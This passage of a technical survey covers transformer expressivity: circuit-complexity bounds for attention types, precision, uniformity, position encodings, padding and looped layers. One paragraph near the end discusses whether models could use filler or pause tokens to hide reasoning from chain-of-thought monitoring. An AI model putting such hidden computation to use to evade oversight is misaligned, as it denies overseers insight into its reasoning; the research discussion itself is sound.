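$$(H+1)^k \, \big(2 \lceil \log_2 (n+1) \rceil + s\big)$$

bits. For bit strings with an end marker, $s = 2$, so at $n = 1{,}000$ the record starts at 22 bits. With one head per layer it grows to 44 bits after one layer and 88 after two. For a fixed number of layers, this is $O(\log n)$ bits. The scores need no more than that either, because only their order matters and the circuit can store each score as a rank.

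One layer of the circuit then has depth 11 and uses no threshold gates. Lookup tables of depth 3 compute all the scores, and more depth-3 tables compare every pair of scores. One level of AND gates finds the positions whose scores no other position exceeds, two levels pick the leftmost of these, and two more copy its record.

Hao and colleagues note that the bound on the size of the records does not hold for heads that average. A unique-hard head over 1,000 positions has at most 1,000 possible choices, but an averaging head may average over any of about $2^{1000}$ subsets of those positions.

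Transformers with unique-hard attention cannot recognise parity or majority, because both are outside AC0, and this conclusion depends on no unproved assumption. The same is true of balanced brackets of a single type. A string of $n$ bits can be converted to brackets by replacing each 0 with an opening bracket and each 1 with a closing one, then adding $n$ opening brackets in front and $n$ closing brackets behind. The result is balanced exactly when the string has equally many 0s and 1s. For example, 1001 becomes `[[[[ ][[] ]]]]`. An AC0 circuit for balanced brackets could therefore be used to check for equal numbers of 0s and 1s, which no AC0 circuit can do.

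Transformers with unique-hard attention can still do some tasks that require finding something rather than counting it. For example, two layers are enough to recognise palindromes. In the first layer, every position attends to its mirror image and records whether the two letters differ. In the second, the last position attends to a recorded mismatch if there is one. In abcca, the second letter, b, differs from its mirror image, c, so the transformer rejects the string. Unique-hard attention is also enough to recognise balanced brackets whose nesting depth has a fixed limit.

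AC0 is often a loose bound for transformers with unique-hard attention. Strobl and colleagues report that one variant recognises exactly the languages definable in first-order logic with "comes before" as the only relation between positions, such as "every a comes before every b". This variant breaks ties to the right, lets each position attend only to earlier ones, and has no position embeddings.

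### Averaging and the step to TC0

The majority transformer from the first section gives all positions the same score, so they are all in $M$. Average-hard attention then gives each one weight $1/n$, as softmax does, and the construction works unchanged. With the same scores, a unique-hard head would return only the first bit. One average-hard head is therefore enough for a transformer to compute majority, which is not in AC0.

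*Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* shows that this construction works in a standard transformer, which also applies layer normalisation to the result. The network computes two numbers, zero and the difference between the counts of 1s and 0s divided by $n$. Normalisation changes both numbers but not which is larger. The paper also reports training one-layer softmax transformers on majority, using strings averaging 50 bits, and testing them on strings averaging up to 250. Those without position embeddings generalised best, and those with the usual sine and cosine embeddings did worst. So training can find a counting solution for majority, though the experiments show this only at modest lengths.

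Average-hard attention can also do everything that unique-hard attention can do with ordinary components and rational numbers. To break ties, the network subtracts a small multiple of the position from each score. Subtracting 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from (2, 2, 0) gives (1.9, 1.8, −0.3), so only the first position has the highest score. The amounts must be small enough not to reverse the order of unequal scores.

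The upper bound for average-hard attention is TC0. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith prove it for transformers that compute with floats, which they define as fractions whose denominator is a power of two. They also require that the output of each embedding, score and local function have at most a constant times as many bits as its input.

In this theorem, the limit of $O(\log n)$ bits is a consequence of the other assumptions. The position $i$ has about $\log_2 n$ bits, so the embedding has $O(\log n)$ bits, and each later function lengthens its input by at most a constant factor. The attention sum is also short, because floats share a small common denominator. For example,

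$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{8} = \frac{7}{8}$$

has the largest denominator of the three terms. Adding $n$ floats of $O(\log n)$ bits again gives a float of $O(\log n)$ bits. With unrestricted fractions, the sum can be much longer, as in the prime-number construction.

The circuit for a head computes the scores from lookup tables and finds the highest score by comparing all pairs. It sets the values at positions outside $M$ to 0 and adds up the rest with threshold gates. It then counts the positions in $M$ with a second sum and divides the total by that count. The division is approximate because some quotients, such as 1/3, are not floats in this sense.

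The proof does not extend to softmax, because an exponential can have far more binary digits than its input. For example, 1,000 has 10 binary digits, but the integer part of $e^{1000}$ has 1,443. Merrill and Sabharwal's later theorem for softmax avoids this by assuming the bit limit from the start. For average-hard attention, Chiang's theorem on exact fractions, described in the previous section, removes the restriction to floats for standard components.

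### Softmax weights spread out with length

Softmax gives every position a positive weight, so a head can never ignore the rest of the text completely. If one position has a score $\gamma$ higher than all the others, which are tied, its weight is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\gamma}}$$

If the top position's score exceeds every other score by a gap of $\gamma = 10$, that position gets 96% of the softmax weight at 1,000 tokens, 69% at 10,000 and 18% at 100,000. Keeping 90% of the weight on it over $n$ tokens requires a gap of at least $\ln(9(n-1))$, which is about 9.1 at a thousand tokens and 16.0 at a million. In a network with fixed weights and vectors of bounded size, the gap has an upper limit, so every head spreads its attention when the input is long enough.

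Hahn used this spreading to prove a limit on parity for softmax attention. He assumes that the output of any local function changes at most in proportion to the change in its input. Changing a single earlier token then shifts the final vector by an amount on the order of $1/n$. On long strings, the network therefore makes nearly the same prediction after one bit is flipped, even though the flip reverses the parity. As $n$ grows, its cross-entropy, the usual training loss, converges to that of random guessing.

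The prediction can still fall on the correct side of one half by a tiny margin. Strobl and colleagues describe a softmax transformer by Chiang and Cholak that recognises parity in this way, using position embeddings that contain $i/n$ and $(-1)^i$. Learning such weights is a separate difficulty. Hahn adds that proving limits on the accuracy of softmax attention as strong as those for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

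A network can counter the spreading by dividing every score by a temperature $\tau$ before applying softmax, which is equivalent to multiplying the query matrix by $1/\tau$. With $\tau = 1/2$, the scores (2, 2, 0) become (4, 4, 0) and the weights become (0.495, 0.495, 0.009). Tied scores stay tied at every temperature, so the weights approach those of average-hard attention as $\tau$ approaches 0.

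How low the temperature must be depends on how the network uses the result. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of constructions, considers looking up a single bit. It is enough for the top score, after dividing by the temperature, to exceed every other score by $\ln(8n)$. Each other position then has at most $1/(8n)$ of the top position's weight, and together they have less than 1/8 of the total. The retrieved value therefore differs from the correct bit by less than 1/8, and a small feed-forward network rounds it to 0 or 1.

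### Exact simulation of average-hard attention

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use softmax attention to simulate any log-precision average-hard transformer with fixed-point numbers, including those that distinguish positions by tiny differences in score. For each input length, a softmax transformer with the same weights and a suitable temperature produces exactly the same output as the average-hard one.

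Fixed-point numbers make this possible because they are evenly spaced. If numbers have $b$ binary places, two different scores differ by at least $2^{-b}$. With $b = O(\log n)$, this smallest gap $\gamma$ is at least one over a polynomial in $n$. The error of a softmax layer is at most proportional to $x_{\max}\, n\, e^{-\gamma/\tau}$, where $x_{\max}$ is the largest number the network can store. The proof chooses $\tau$ so that this error is smaller than the rounding step:

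$$\frac{1}{\tau} > \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln\!\big(2^{b+2}\, K\, x_{\max}\, n\big)$$

Here $K$ is a constant that depends on the network. For $n = 1{,}024$, ten binary places, $x_{\max}$ of about 1,024 and $K = 1$, the right side is about 22,700. Rounding up to a power of two gives $1/\tau = 32{,}768$. After division by $\tau$, two scores that differ by 1/1,024 are 32 apart, and the lower one gets about $10^{-14}$ times the weight of the higher one.

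Rounding after each layer removes the error, so both networks start the next layer from the same vectors. This can fail when an average lies exactly halfway between two fixed-point numbers, because any weight left on the lower scores could change which way it rounds. *The Transformer Cookbook* suggests lowering the temperature until the exponentials of all the lower scores round to zero, which makes the softmax weights exactly equal to the average-hard weights.

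The simulation relies on two allowances. The scaled scores can be too large for the network's number format, so the attention layer uses a constant factor more bits internally and then rounds its output. More importantly, the temperature changes with $n$, so the simulation uses a family of slightly different softmax transformers, one for each input length. A machine with logarithmic memory can compute the temperature, so the family is still logspace-uniform.

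Nobody knows whether a softmax transformer with one fixed set of parameters can simulate every average-hard transformer. The difficulty is that the smallest gap between scores may shrink as $n$ grows, while a fixed query matrix multiplies all scores by the same factor at every length. Svete and colleagues suspect that the parameters must depend on $n$ in some way. Their lemma converts average-hard transformers to softmax ones, but not the reverse. They also show that, with enough padding, both types recognise exactly the languages in logspace-uniform TC0.

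### How much the choice matters

The main divide is between unique-hard attention and the other two types, because a single head can count only if it averages over positions. It also needs enough precision to store the count. Svete and colleagues place average-hard and softmax transformers in AC0 as well when precision is constant and the result is rounded after every addition.

At log precision, the TC0 bound covers unique-hard, average-hard and softmax attention. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof allows any score function, and the two hard rules add only the comparisons needed to find the highest score, which AC0 circuits can do. Average-hard transformers are convenient for constructions, but the upper bound for softmax does not depend on treating trained attention as average-hard.

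Softmax with limited precision is the most faithful of the three because trained models use softmax. Of the two simplifications, average-hard attention has better support. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith cite experiments in which transformers solved counting tasks with uniform attention, which unique-hard attention excludes. They also cite a 2021 paper by Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, which found that several pretrained models, including RoBERTa and T5, were approximately saturated, meaning that their attention was close to average-hard. The paper attributes this to weight growth during training. Larger query and key matrices scale up the attention scores, which has the same effect as lowering the softmax temperature.

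This evidence comes from models several generations old, and RoBERTa reads at most 512 tokens. At that length, a head with a gap of 10 puts 98% of its weight on one position, which is almost hard attention. At 100,000 tokens, the same gap puts only 18% there, so approximate saturation on short texts does not show that attention is also nearly saturated on the much longer texts models read today.

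## How the circuit and the transformer are built for each input length

The TC0 bound also depends on what the circuits for different input lengths have in common. Suppose we number all computer programs, and let a language contain the string of $n$ ones exactly when program $n$ halts. No algorithm decides this language, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. But a circuit family recognises it. If program $n$ halts, the circuit for length $n$ is a single AND gate that checks that every input is 1. If the program runs forever, the circuit always outputs 0. No algorithm can produce the right circuit for every $n$, but the definition of a circuit family only requires the circuits to exist.

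Merrill and Sabharwal use this example to show why a non-uniform bound is hard to interpret. Non-uniform TC0, and even non-uniform AC0, contains undecidable languages, so neither class lies inside L or P. The proof that transformers cannot solve propositional planning needs TC0 to lie inside L, so it fails for non-uniform circuits. The problem is less serious for AC0, because parity and majority are outside even non-uniform AC0. Nobody has proved comparable lower bounds for non-uniform TC0.

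If a computer can calculate a transformer's weights and position embeddings, it can run the transformer, so the transformer's language is decidable. Non-uniform TC0 also contains undecidable languages, so the non-uniform bound is loose. This is because the proof ignores how similar the circuits for different input lengths are.

Later proofs removed this weakness, as an overview by Chiang shows. The theorems by Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith for average-hard attention and by Bingbin Liu and colleagues for softmax give non-uniform circuits. In 2023, Strobl obtained logspace-uniform circuits for average-hard attention, and Merrill and Sabharwal did the same for softmax in their parallelism paper. They then proved DLOGTIME uniformity for softmax in their paper on logic, and Chiang proved it for both types of attention at much higher precision.

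### Printing the circuit with little memory

A machine that prints circuits needs a way to write them as text. Merrill and Sabharwal number the gates from 0 and list them in order. In their notation, an X is an input bit. A threshold gate consists of a direction, a code for the threshold, and one pointer for each of its inputs. A pointer is the symbol & followed by as many 1s as the number of the gate it refers to. The majority of three bits becomes

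```
X X X >= 110 & &1 &11
```

The code 110 means that the gate has three inputs and a threshold of 2. The pointers refer to gates 0, 1 and 2, which are the input bits.

Under logspace uniformity, the machine has only $O(\log n)$ memory. The text it produces is far longer, but the machine writes each symbol to an output that it never reads again, so it needs memory only for its counters and its current calculation.

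Most of the circuit for a transformer consists of lookup tables. To print the table for a function $f$ of one 20-bit vector, the machine keeps the current input $x$ in a 20-bit counter. It prints the AND gate for $x$, adds 1 to the counter, and repeats until it has covered all inputs. Then it prints the OR gates, one for each output bit. For each OR gate, it runs through all values of $x$ again, computes $f(x)$, and prints a pointer to the AND gate for $x$ whenever the corresponding bit of $f(x)$ is 1. This works because computing $f$ takes only $O(\log n)$ memory.

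The machine must also connect the tables to one another without storing what it has printed. Merrill and Sabharwal add unused gates to each copy of a table until all copies have the same size $z$, with the output at the end. If the copies start after gate $w$, the last gate of copy $j$ is gate $w + zj$. The machine can therefore calculate the address of any value from a few counters, such as the current layer, head and position.

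### Answering questions in logarithmic time

A machine with $O(\log n)$ memory can still run for polynomially many steps. DLOGTIME uniformity allows only $O(\log n)$ steps, far too few to print a circuit, so the machine answers questions about it instead. In the definition by Merrill and Sabharwal, there are two kinds of question:

- What type of gate is gate $i$ in the circuit for length $n$?
- Does gate $i$ feed into gate $j$, and if so, as which of its inputs?

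If the circuit has $n^6$ gates, a gate number has about $6 \log_2 n$ bits, or 60 bits for $n = 1{,}024$. The machine has time to read such numbers and go over them a constant number of times, but not to loop over all positions in the text. A logspace machine could print the whole circuit by computing the answers to both questions for every pair of gates, so every DLOGTIME-uniform family is also logspace-uniform.

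The lookup tables of the earlier proof can violate the stricter condition. An OR gate in a table has a wire from the AND gate for $x$ exactly when the corresponding bit of $f(x)$ is 1. To check whether this wire exists, the machine has to compute that bit, which may take polynomially many steps even if $f$ needs little memory. The later proof avoids this problem because it covers only the components of a real transformer, and uniform circuits for their arithmetic, including division, were already available.

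To answer a question about gate $i$, the machine must also find out which component the gate belongs to. If all components occupy blocks of equal size, this means dividing $i$ by the block size. Ordinary long division of two numbers with $O(\log n)$ bits takes about $(\log n)^2$ steps, which is too many. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore make the block size a power of two, so that the machine only has to cut the binary number in two. With blocks of $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ gates, gate 1,000,000 is

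$$1111\;\;0100001001000000$$

The first four digits give the block number, 15, and the other 16 digits give the position within that block, 16,960. Components that do not fill their block get extra gates that pass their input on unchanged.

Every position in the text has the same column of blocks, and the number of blocks in a column does not depend on $n$. The machine can therefore find a block's type by dividing its number by a constant, which takes $O(\log n)$ steps. Wires connect different columns only where attention collects vectors from other positions. If the model has a mask, the machine compares the two column numbers to check that the wire does not come from a later position.

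Every log-precision transformer with fixed parameters therefore has a DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 circuit family, the form of the bound needed for the unconditional result on the permanent. Nobody knows whether DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 is smaller than logspace-uniform TC0. Logspace-uniform TC0 lies inside L, so a proof that it is would also separate DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 from L.

### One sentence for all lengths

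David Barrington, Neil Immerman and Howard Straubing showed in 1990 that DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 contains exactly the languages definable in first-order logic with majority quantifiers, or FO(M). Merrill and Sabharwal describe log-precision transformers in this logic. If a transformer's parameters are fixed, a single FO(M) sentence is true of exactly the strings that the transformer accepts, whatever their length.

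The variables in such a sentence stand for positions, and $a(i)$ means that token $i$ is an a. Besides "there exists" ($\exists$) and "for all" ($\forall$), the logic has the majority quantifier $\mathsf{M}$. The formula $\mathsf{M}i.\,\varphi(i)$ is true if $\varphi(i)$ holds for at least half of the positions from 1 to $n$. Merrill and Sabharwal give a sentence for the strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's:

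$$\mathsf{M}i.\,a(i) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{M}j.\,b(j) \;\wedge\; \neg \exists k, \ell.\, \big( a(k) \wedge b(\ell) \wedge \ell < k \big)$$

If a and b are the only letters and each fills at least half of the positions, then each fills exactly half. The rest of the sentence excludes strings in which a b comes before an a. The sentence is therefore true of aabb. It is false of abbb, where only a quarter of the positions contain an a, and of abab, where a b comes before the second a.

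A sentence is easy to turn into circuits. For inputs of length $n$, $\exists$ becomes an OR gate with $n$ inputs, $\forall$ an AND gate with $n$ inputs, and $\mathsf{M}$ a threshold gate that tests for at least $n/2$ ones. Nested quantifiers become successive levels of gates. The same finite sentence describes the circuits for every $n$, so their depth is constant.

Translating a circuit family into a sentence is harder because the sentence must refer to gates, while its variables range only over the $n$ positions. Six variables together can identify $n^6$ different gates. The sentence can then express which gates have wires between them by using a predicate $\mathrm{bit}(i, j)$, which is true if the $j$-th binary digit of position $i$ is 1.

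Integer division is complete for FO(M). So for any log-precision transformer with fixed parameters and any input, there are integers $a$ and $b$ such that the transformer's yes/no answer is a particular binary digit of $a/b$, rounded down. Formulas without majority quantifiers can define $a$, $b$ and the place of the digit, so one division can replace all the counting in the forward pass, although the integers may be very long.

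Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that FO(M) could help researchers interpret trained models, but they leave translating real models to future work. Each part of an FO(M) sentence states a condition on the input, whereas a transformer layer turns one set of vectors into another, and the vectors have no obvious meaning. The theorem guarantees that a sentence exists for each model, but a sentence that reproduces billions of weights might be no easier to read than the weights.

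### Fixed weights or a transformer for each length

The uniformity of the circuits determines how strong the bound is, while the uniformity of the transformer determines which networks it covers. The theorem on logic assumes the same parameters for every input length, although the precision and the position embeddings may depend on $n$. Svete and colleagues call a transformer fully uniform if the same parameters and position-encoding scheme handle every length. They also study logspace-uniform families, which have a separate transformer for each length. One logspace machine must print the transformer for length $n$, and another must compute the encoding of any position.

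Theorists need a family of networks whenever the network has to change with $n$. A network whose width grows with $n$ cannot keep the same parameters, because longer vectors need larger matrices. Simulating average-hard attention with softmax also requires a family, because the softmax temperature depends on $n$.

For log precision, the bounds become less uniform as the transformers do:

| Transformers | Circuits in the upper bound |
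|---|---|
| one set of parameters, with easily computed position embeddings | DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 |
| a family that a logspace machine can print | logspace-uniform TC0 |
| an unrelated transformer for each length | non-uniform TC0 |

Merrill and Sabharwal extend the result in the first row to parameters that grow with $n$, as long as a machine can answer queries about them in $O(\log n)$ time.

Allowing a different transformer for each input length makes an impossibility result stronger and a construction weaker. For example, the AC0 bound of Li and colleagues covers such families, so it also covers every transformer with a single set of weights. A construction that uses a different transformer for each length does not show that one trained model could solve the problem at all lengths.

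### Position encodings as a source of power

Even with fixed weights, unrestricted position encodings can make a transformer far too powerful, because they work as a table that attention can search. Suppose the input has $n$ tokens, numbered from 0, and token 0 is a start marker. We want to know whether the number $k$ of 1s has some property, such as being odd. Let the encoding of position $i$ contain $i/n$, $(i/n)^2$ and a bit $f(i)$, which is 1 if the number $i$ has the property. In the first layer, the last position averages over the whole input to find $k/n$. In the second, it gives position $i$ the score

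$$2 \cdot \frac{k}{n} \cdot \frac{i}{n} - \left(\frac{i}{n}\right)^2$$

The score is highest at $i = k$, so a hard-attention head retrieves $f(k)$. For $n = 10$ and $k = 3$, positions 2, 3 and 4 get scores of 0.08, 0.09 and 0.08.

The weights are the same for every length and every property, and only the table $f$ changes. The network recognises parity if $f(i)$ records whether $i$ is odd, and an undecidable language if $f(i)$ records whether program $i$ halts.

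Uniform bounds must therefore restrict the encodings. Merrill and Sabharwal require encodings that a machine can compute in $O(\log n)$ time, which they say is true of the standard choices. Svete and colleagues allow any encoding that a machine can compute with $O(\log n)$ memory. Such encodings can contain quotients and remainders, for example, which they say constant-precision transformers cannot compute on their own.

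An encoding can even store a circuit. Svete and colleagues give the circuit's parts positions of their own, which requires padding, and let the encodings specify which parts belong together. They write a pointer to position $t$ as two numbers:

$$\left( \sqrt{\frac{1}{t}},\; \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{t}} \right)$$

All these vectors have length 1, so the dot product of two of them is largest when they are equal. The pointer to position 4 is (0.500, 0.866). Its dot product with the vector for position 4 is 1, compared with 0.996 for position 3 and 0.998 for position 5, so attention can pick out position 4. The difference shrinks as the input grows, but for $n$ positions it is at least $1/(2n^4)$, so $O(\log n)$ bits are enough to detect it.

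In this construction, the machine that computes the encodings also supplies the circuit, and the transformer only evaluates it. The transformer can therefore use the result of a logspace computation on the position numbers without being able to perform every logspace computation on the text. This distinction also matters when padding turns the upper bounds into exact characterisations.

A trained model normally has one set of weights for all lengths, so fully uniform transformers describe it better than families do. The positional encodings of fully uniform transformers can still be unrealistic. For example, a model that generates text cannot compute $i/n$ when it processes token $i$, because the final length $n$ is not yet determined.

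### A circuit as extra input

Instead of storing the circuit in its position encodings, a transformer can receive it as part of the input. This is how the $2d$-layer transformer that Merrill and Sabharwal construct evaluates threshold circuits of depth $d$. The circuit's description comes first, followed by the bits on which to evaluate it. For the majority circuit above and the bits 1, 0 and 1, the input is

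```
X X X >= 110 & &1 &11 1 0 1
```

The construction uses average-hard attention and the encoding $i/n$, and it evaluates the circuit as follows.

1. Each X looks up its bit at the end of the input, so the three X's store 1, 0 and 1.
2. The gate symbol >= attends to its threshold code, 110, and finds that 2/3 of its digits are 1s.
3. Each & finds the gate it points to and copies its value.
4. The gate symbol averages the values of its own pointers and gets 2/3. This is not below the threshold, so the gate outputs 1.

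In a deeper circuit, steps 3 and 4 repeat at every level. The weights are the same for any circuit of depth $d$ that the input describes, so the transformer acts as an interpreter that runs the circuit as a program.

In complexity theory, *advice* is extra input that can depend only on the length of the string. If the advice for length $n$ describes the circuit for length $n$, a transformer can recognise any language in non-uniform TC0. This includes the halting language from the start of this section, although in that case the advice already contains the answer. A log-precision transformer with polynomial-length advice cannot recognise any language outside non-uniform TC0, because the TC0 circuit that simulates the transformer can have the advice built in.

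Merrill and Sabharwal relate their construction to instruction following, where a model receives a description of a task together with an input. Matthew Finlayson and colleagues had earlier studied instructions written as regular expressions, which describe the languages that finite automata recognise. Threshold circuits can describe counting and arithmetic tasks that regular expressions cannot.

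The result shows that a transformer with suitable weights can follow every instruction of this form without error. It does not show that training would find such weights, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that they constructed theirs by hand. The instruction must also be a complete circuit, whereas a person who asks a language model to sort a list gives only the goal and leaves the model to find the procedure. Even when the circuit is known, its description can be much longer than the circuit's input. In this notation, a single pointer to gate 1,000,000 takes a million and one symbols.

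Evaluating circuits of arbitrary depth is P-complete, so no log-precision transformer can do it for all circuits unless TC0 = P. Merrill and Sabharwal contrast transformers with LSTMs, recurrent networks that cannot evaluate Boolean formulas, but their transformer construction handles only formulas whose nesting depth has a fixed limit.

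## Padding, extra depth and generated tokens

The upper bound places every fixed-depth, log-precision transformer in TC0, but it leaves open whether such transformers can solve every problem in TC0. They may not be able to, because an attention head compares $n^2$ pairs of positions on an input of $n$ tokens, whereas a TC0 circuit may have $n^3$ or $n^{10}$ gates at a single level.

Padding appends filler tokens, such as dots, which carry no information but give the transformer more positions to compute in. With $n^2$ filler tokens, each head compares about $n^4$ pairs. The TC0 upper bound still holds for any polynomial amount of padding. An input padded to length $n^k$ needs $k \log n$ bits to label its positions, which is still $O(\log n)$, and a circuit whose size is polynomial in $n^k$ also has size polynomial in $n$.

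### A token for every assignment or gate

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that transformers with polynomially many padding tokens recognize exactly the languages in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0. They start from a logic with majority quantifiers that has a sentence for every language in this class. If a sentence uses $k$ variables, the transformer gets $n^k$ padding tokens on an input of length $n$, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables.

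Take the sentence "some b comes before some a":

$$\exists k\, \exists \ell.\; a(k) \wedge b(\ell) \wedge \ell < k$$

For the string aba, there are nine filler tokens, numbered 0 to 8. Token 7 divides its number by 3 and gets quotient 2 and remainder 1, so it stands for the third position as $k$ and the second as $\ell$. It looks up the letters there, an a and a b, compares the positions, and finds that the condition holds. It fails for the other eight tokens:

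| | $\ell = 1$ | $\ell = 2$ | $\ell = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $k = 2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $k = 3$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To evaluate $\exists \ell$, every token averages over the tokens with the same $k$. The averages are 0, 0 and 1/3, and any average above $1/(2n) = 1/6$ counts as true. To evaluate $\exists k$, every token averages these truth values over the tokens with the same $\ell$ and again gets 1/3, so the sentence is true. "For all" uses a threshold just below 1, and majority uses 1/2. Each level of nesting takes one layer, so the number of layers depends on the sentence and not on $n$.

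Earlier attempts got stuck on the predicate that reads the binary digits of a position. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid handling it separately by using an equivalent logic that can express it with a majority quantifier over pairs of positions.

Average-hard transformers with one set of parameters, log precision and polynomial padding recognise exactly DLOGTIME-uniform TC0. The construction needs a start marker and a slightly generalised layer normalisation, which can act on a chosen part of a vector. It needs no position embeddings if the model has a causal mask, which hides later positions. The only drawback of the mask is that the model needs more padding. To simulate an unmasked network with $L$ layers, the model uses $L$ blocks of $n$ filler tokens. Each block attends to the one before it, which gives it access to all the information the unmasked network would have had.

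*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) instead gives every gate and wire of a circuit its own filler token. The position encodings record which wires belong to which gates. One layer copies a value to each wire's token, and the next adds up the wire values at each gate. The feed-forward network then turns the sum into the gate's output. The parity circuit for five bits in the first section has 10 gates and 39 wires, so it needs 49 filler tokens, and its three levels take six layers.

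These transformers use softmax attention and round after every addition. Their parameters may differ between input lengths if a logspace machine can generate them. With polynomial padding and vectors of $O(\log n)$ entries, they recognise exactly logspace-uniform TC0 at log precision and exactly logspace-uniform AC0 at constant precision, where heads cannot count. The AC0 result assumes that a total outside the allowed range is set to the nearest limit. If totals wrapped around instead, constant-precision transformers could compute parity, and their upper bound would be the larger class ACC0.

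Showing that a transformer needs the padding is harder. London and Kanade prove that it does at constant precision, for families whose parameters can be unrelated at different input lengths. Circuits whose size is some fixed power of $n$ can simulate any unpadded transformer of this kind, but some functions in non-uniform AC0 need circuits that grow as a higher power of $n$. For logspace-uniform families, they prove a gap only between networks of the same depth, and only if the padding is quasi-polynomial, for example $2^{(\log n)^2}$ tokens, which is about $10^{30}$ for $n = 1{,}024$.

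London and Kanade cannot prove any gap at log precision because the best lower bounds on the number of wires in a TC0 circuit are below $n^2$, and a circuit that simulates attention already has about $n^2$ wires.

### Precision and depth matter most

Svete and colleagues ask how much these characterisations depend on the details of the model. They multiply the number of entries in a vector by the bits per entry, which gives the number of bits stored at each position. This product must grow at least as fast as $\log n$, because otherwise the network cannot tell all its positions apart. Once it does, and the input has polynomial padding, the type of attention and the width no longer matter. Their results cover logspace-uniform families with at most polynomial width:

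| Depth | Constant precision | Logarithmic or polynomial precision |
|---|---|---|
| constant | logspace-uniform AC0 | logspace-uniform TC0 |
| $\log^d n$, for $d \geq 1$ | DLOGTIME-uniform $\mathrm{AC}^d$ | DLOGTIME-uniform $\mathrm{TC}^d$ |

The classes $\mathrm{AC}^d$ and $\mathrm{TC}^d$ have the same gates as AC0 and TC0, but their circuits may have depth $O(\log^d n)$.

To meet the condition, a vector needs at least about $\log n$ entries at constant precision, but only a constant number at log precision. Growing precision can therefore make up for small width. Growing width cannot make up for constant precision, because attention averages each entry separately. A constant-precision transformer of fixed depth therefore stays within AC0 even at polynomial width.

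Without padding, all these classes are still upper bounds, but Svete and colleagues conjecture that they are no longer exact for transformers that store about $\log n$ bits at each position. If they are right, these unpadded transformers cannot compute everything in uniform AC0 when they have constant precision, or everything in uniform TC0 when they have log precision. The conjecture would fail if circuits of some fixed polynomial size could compute everything in the class, which nobody has ruled out for uniform AC0 or for TC0.

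### Experiments with filler tokens

Researchers tried filler tokens before these theorems existed. According to London and Kanade, Goyal and colleagues (2024) pretrained a model to use up to 50 pause tokens before answering, and it improved on benchmarks of commonsense questions and school mathematics. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), by Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman, showed that transformers trained to use dots as filler did better on simple mathematical tasks. It also cited tests in which the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering directly.

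London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers to compute parity on strings of 20 to 300 bits. With a causal mask and no padding, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. Without the mask, it stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and a masked model with $n$ pause tokens did better still. All three models also received intermediate targets, because training on the final answer alone never beat chance. The unmasked and padded models learned whether the string contained at least one 1, at least two, and so on. The masked model without padding learned the parity of each prefix instead, because its earlier positions cannot attend to the whole string. Its poor result may therefore be partly due to its different targets. The padded and unmasked models shared the same targets, so comparing them is more reliable, and the comparison suggests that extra positions help even when every position can already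 attend to the whole input.

Later language models can use filler tokens without special training. In December 2025, Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* tested models on fairly easy competition math problems that they had to answer immediately. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two open-weights models on questions that require recalling two numerical facts and adding them.

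| Model | Task | Filler | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | competition mathematics | counting sequence | 45% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | sum of two facts | 50 dots | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Kimi K2 | sum of two facts | 50 counting tokens | 27.3% | 35.6% |

*Reading Between the Dots* offers two kinds of evidence that filler does more than change how the model interprets the prompt. First, filler placed before the question gave no gain, as the theory predicts for a masked model, because positions before the question cannot compute anything about it. Second, transplanting the stored keys and values at the filler positions from one example to another swapped the models' outputs, so those positions contained information that determined the answer. Redwood Research found a similar gain when it repeated the problem many times instead of adding filler,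 which also gives the model more positions from which it can read the full problem.

The effect depends strongly on the task and the filler. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), every kind of filler helped Qwen3-235B on a variable-counting task, but none helped on an arithmetic task, where accuracy stayed near zero. On multiplication of four-digit numbers, using Fibonacci numbers as filler raised accuracy by 1.5%, while lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced it to almost zero. Ordinary chain of thought still did better than filler. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains of up to 12 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, mostly for smaller models. Adding more than 64 copies of a model's own padding token severely reduced performance in three of the four models.

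These experiments show that trained models can use extra positions, but they do not test the theorems on padding. A sentence with three variables over a 1,000-token input would need a billion filler tokens, and the models in the table received far fewer. Svete and colleagues point out that existing constructions do not establish the minimum padding a particular problem needs. A few dozen filler tokens may help a particular model answer a short question even if an unpadded transformer with different weights could have answered it.

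London and Kanade considered whether models could use pause tokens to hide their reasoning and judged the risk limited. They argued that pause tokens help only with parallel work, and that models need suitable training to use them. Later results weaken the argument about training, since DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 benefited from filler tokens without such training. The argument about parallel work still holds, because filler tokens pass through the same fixed number of layers as the rest of the input and so add no serial depth.

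### Repeating the layers

Serial depth is a separate resource from padding. London and Kanade prove that, at constant precision, transformers of any given depth can solve fewer problems than transformers of some greater depth, even if both get polynomial padding.

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so its depth can grow with $n$ while its parameters stay fixed. In their padding paper, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that average-hard transformers with polynomial padding and $O(\log^d n)$ repetitions recognise exactly $\mathrm{TC}^d$, for every $d \geq 1$.

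Their proof uses complete problems to build up the network's abilities:

1. A padded transformer of fixed depth can carry out very simple translations between problems, because these are in TC0.
2. With about $\log n$ repetitions, it can also decide whether a directed graph has a path between two given points. This problem is complete for NL, the version of L in which the machine may guess. The transformer can therefore solve every problem in NL, and so carry out every translation that needs only logarithmic memory.
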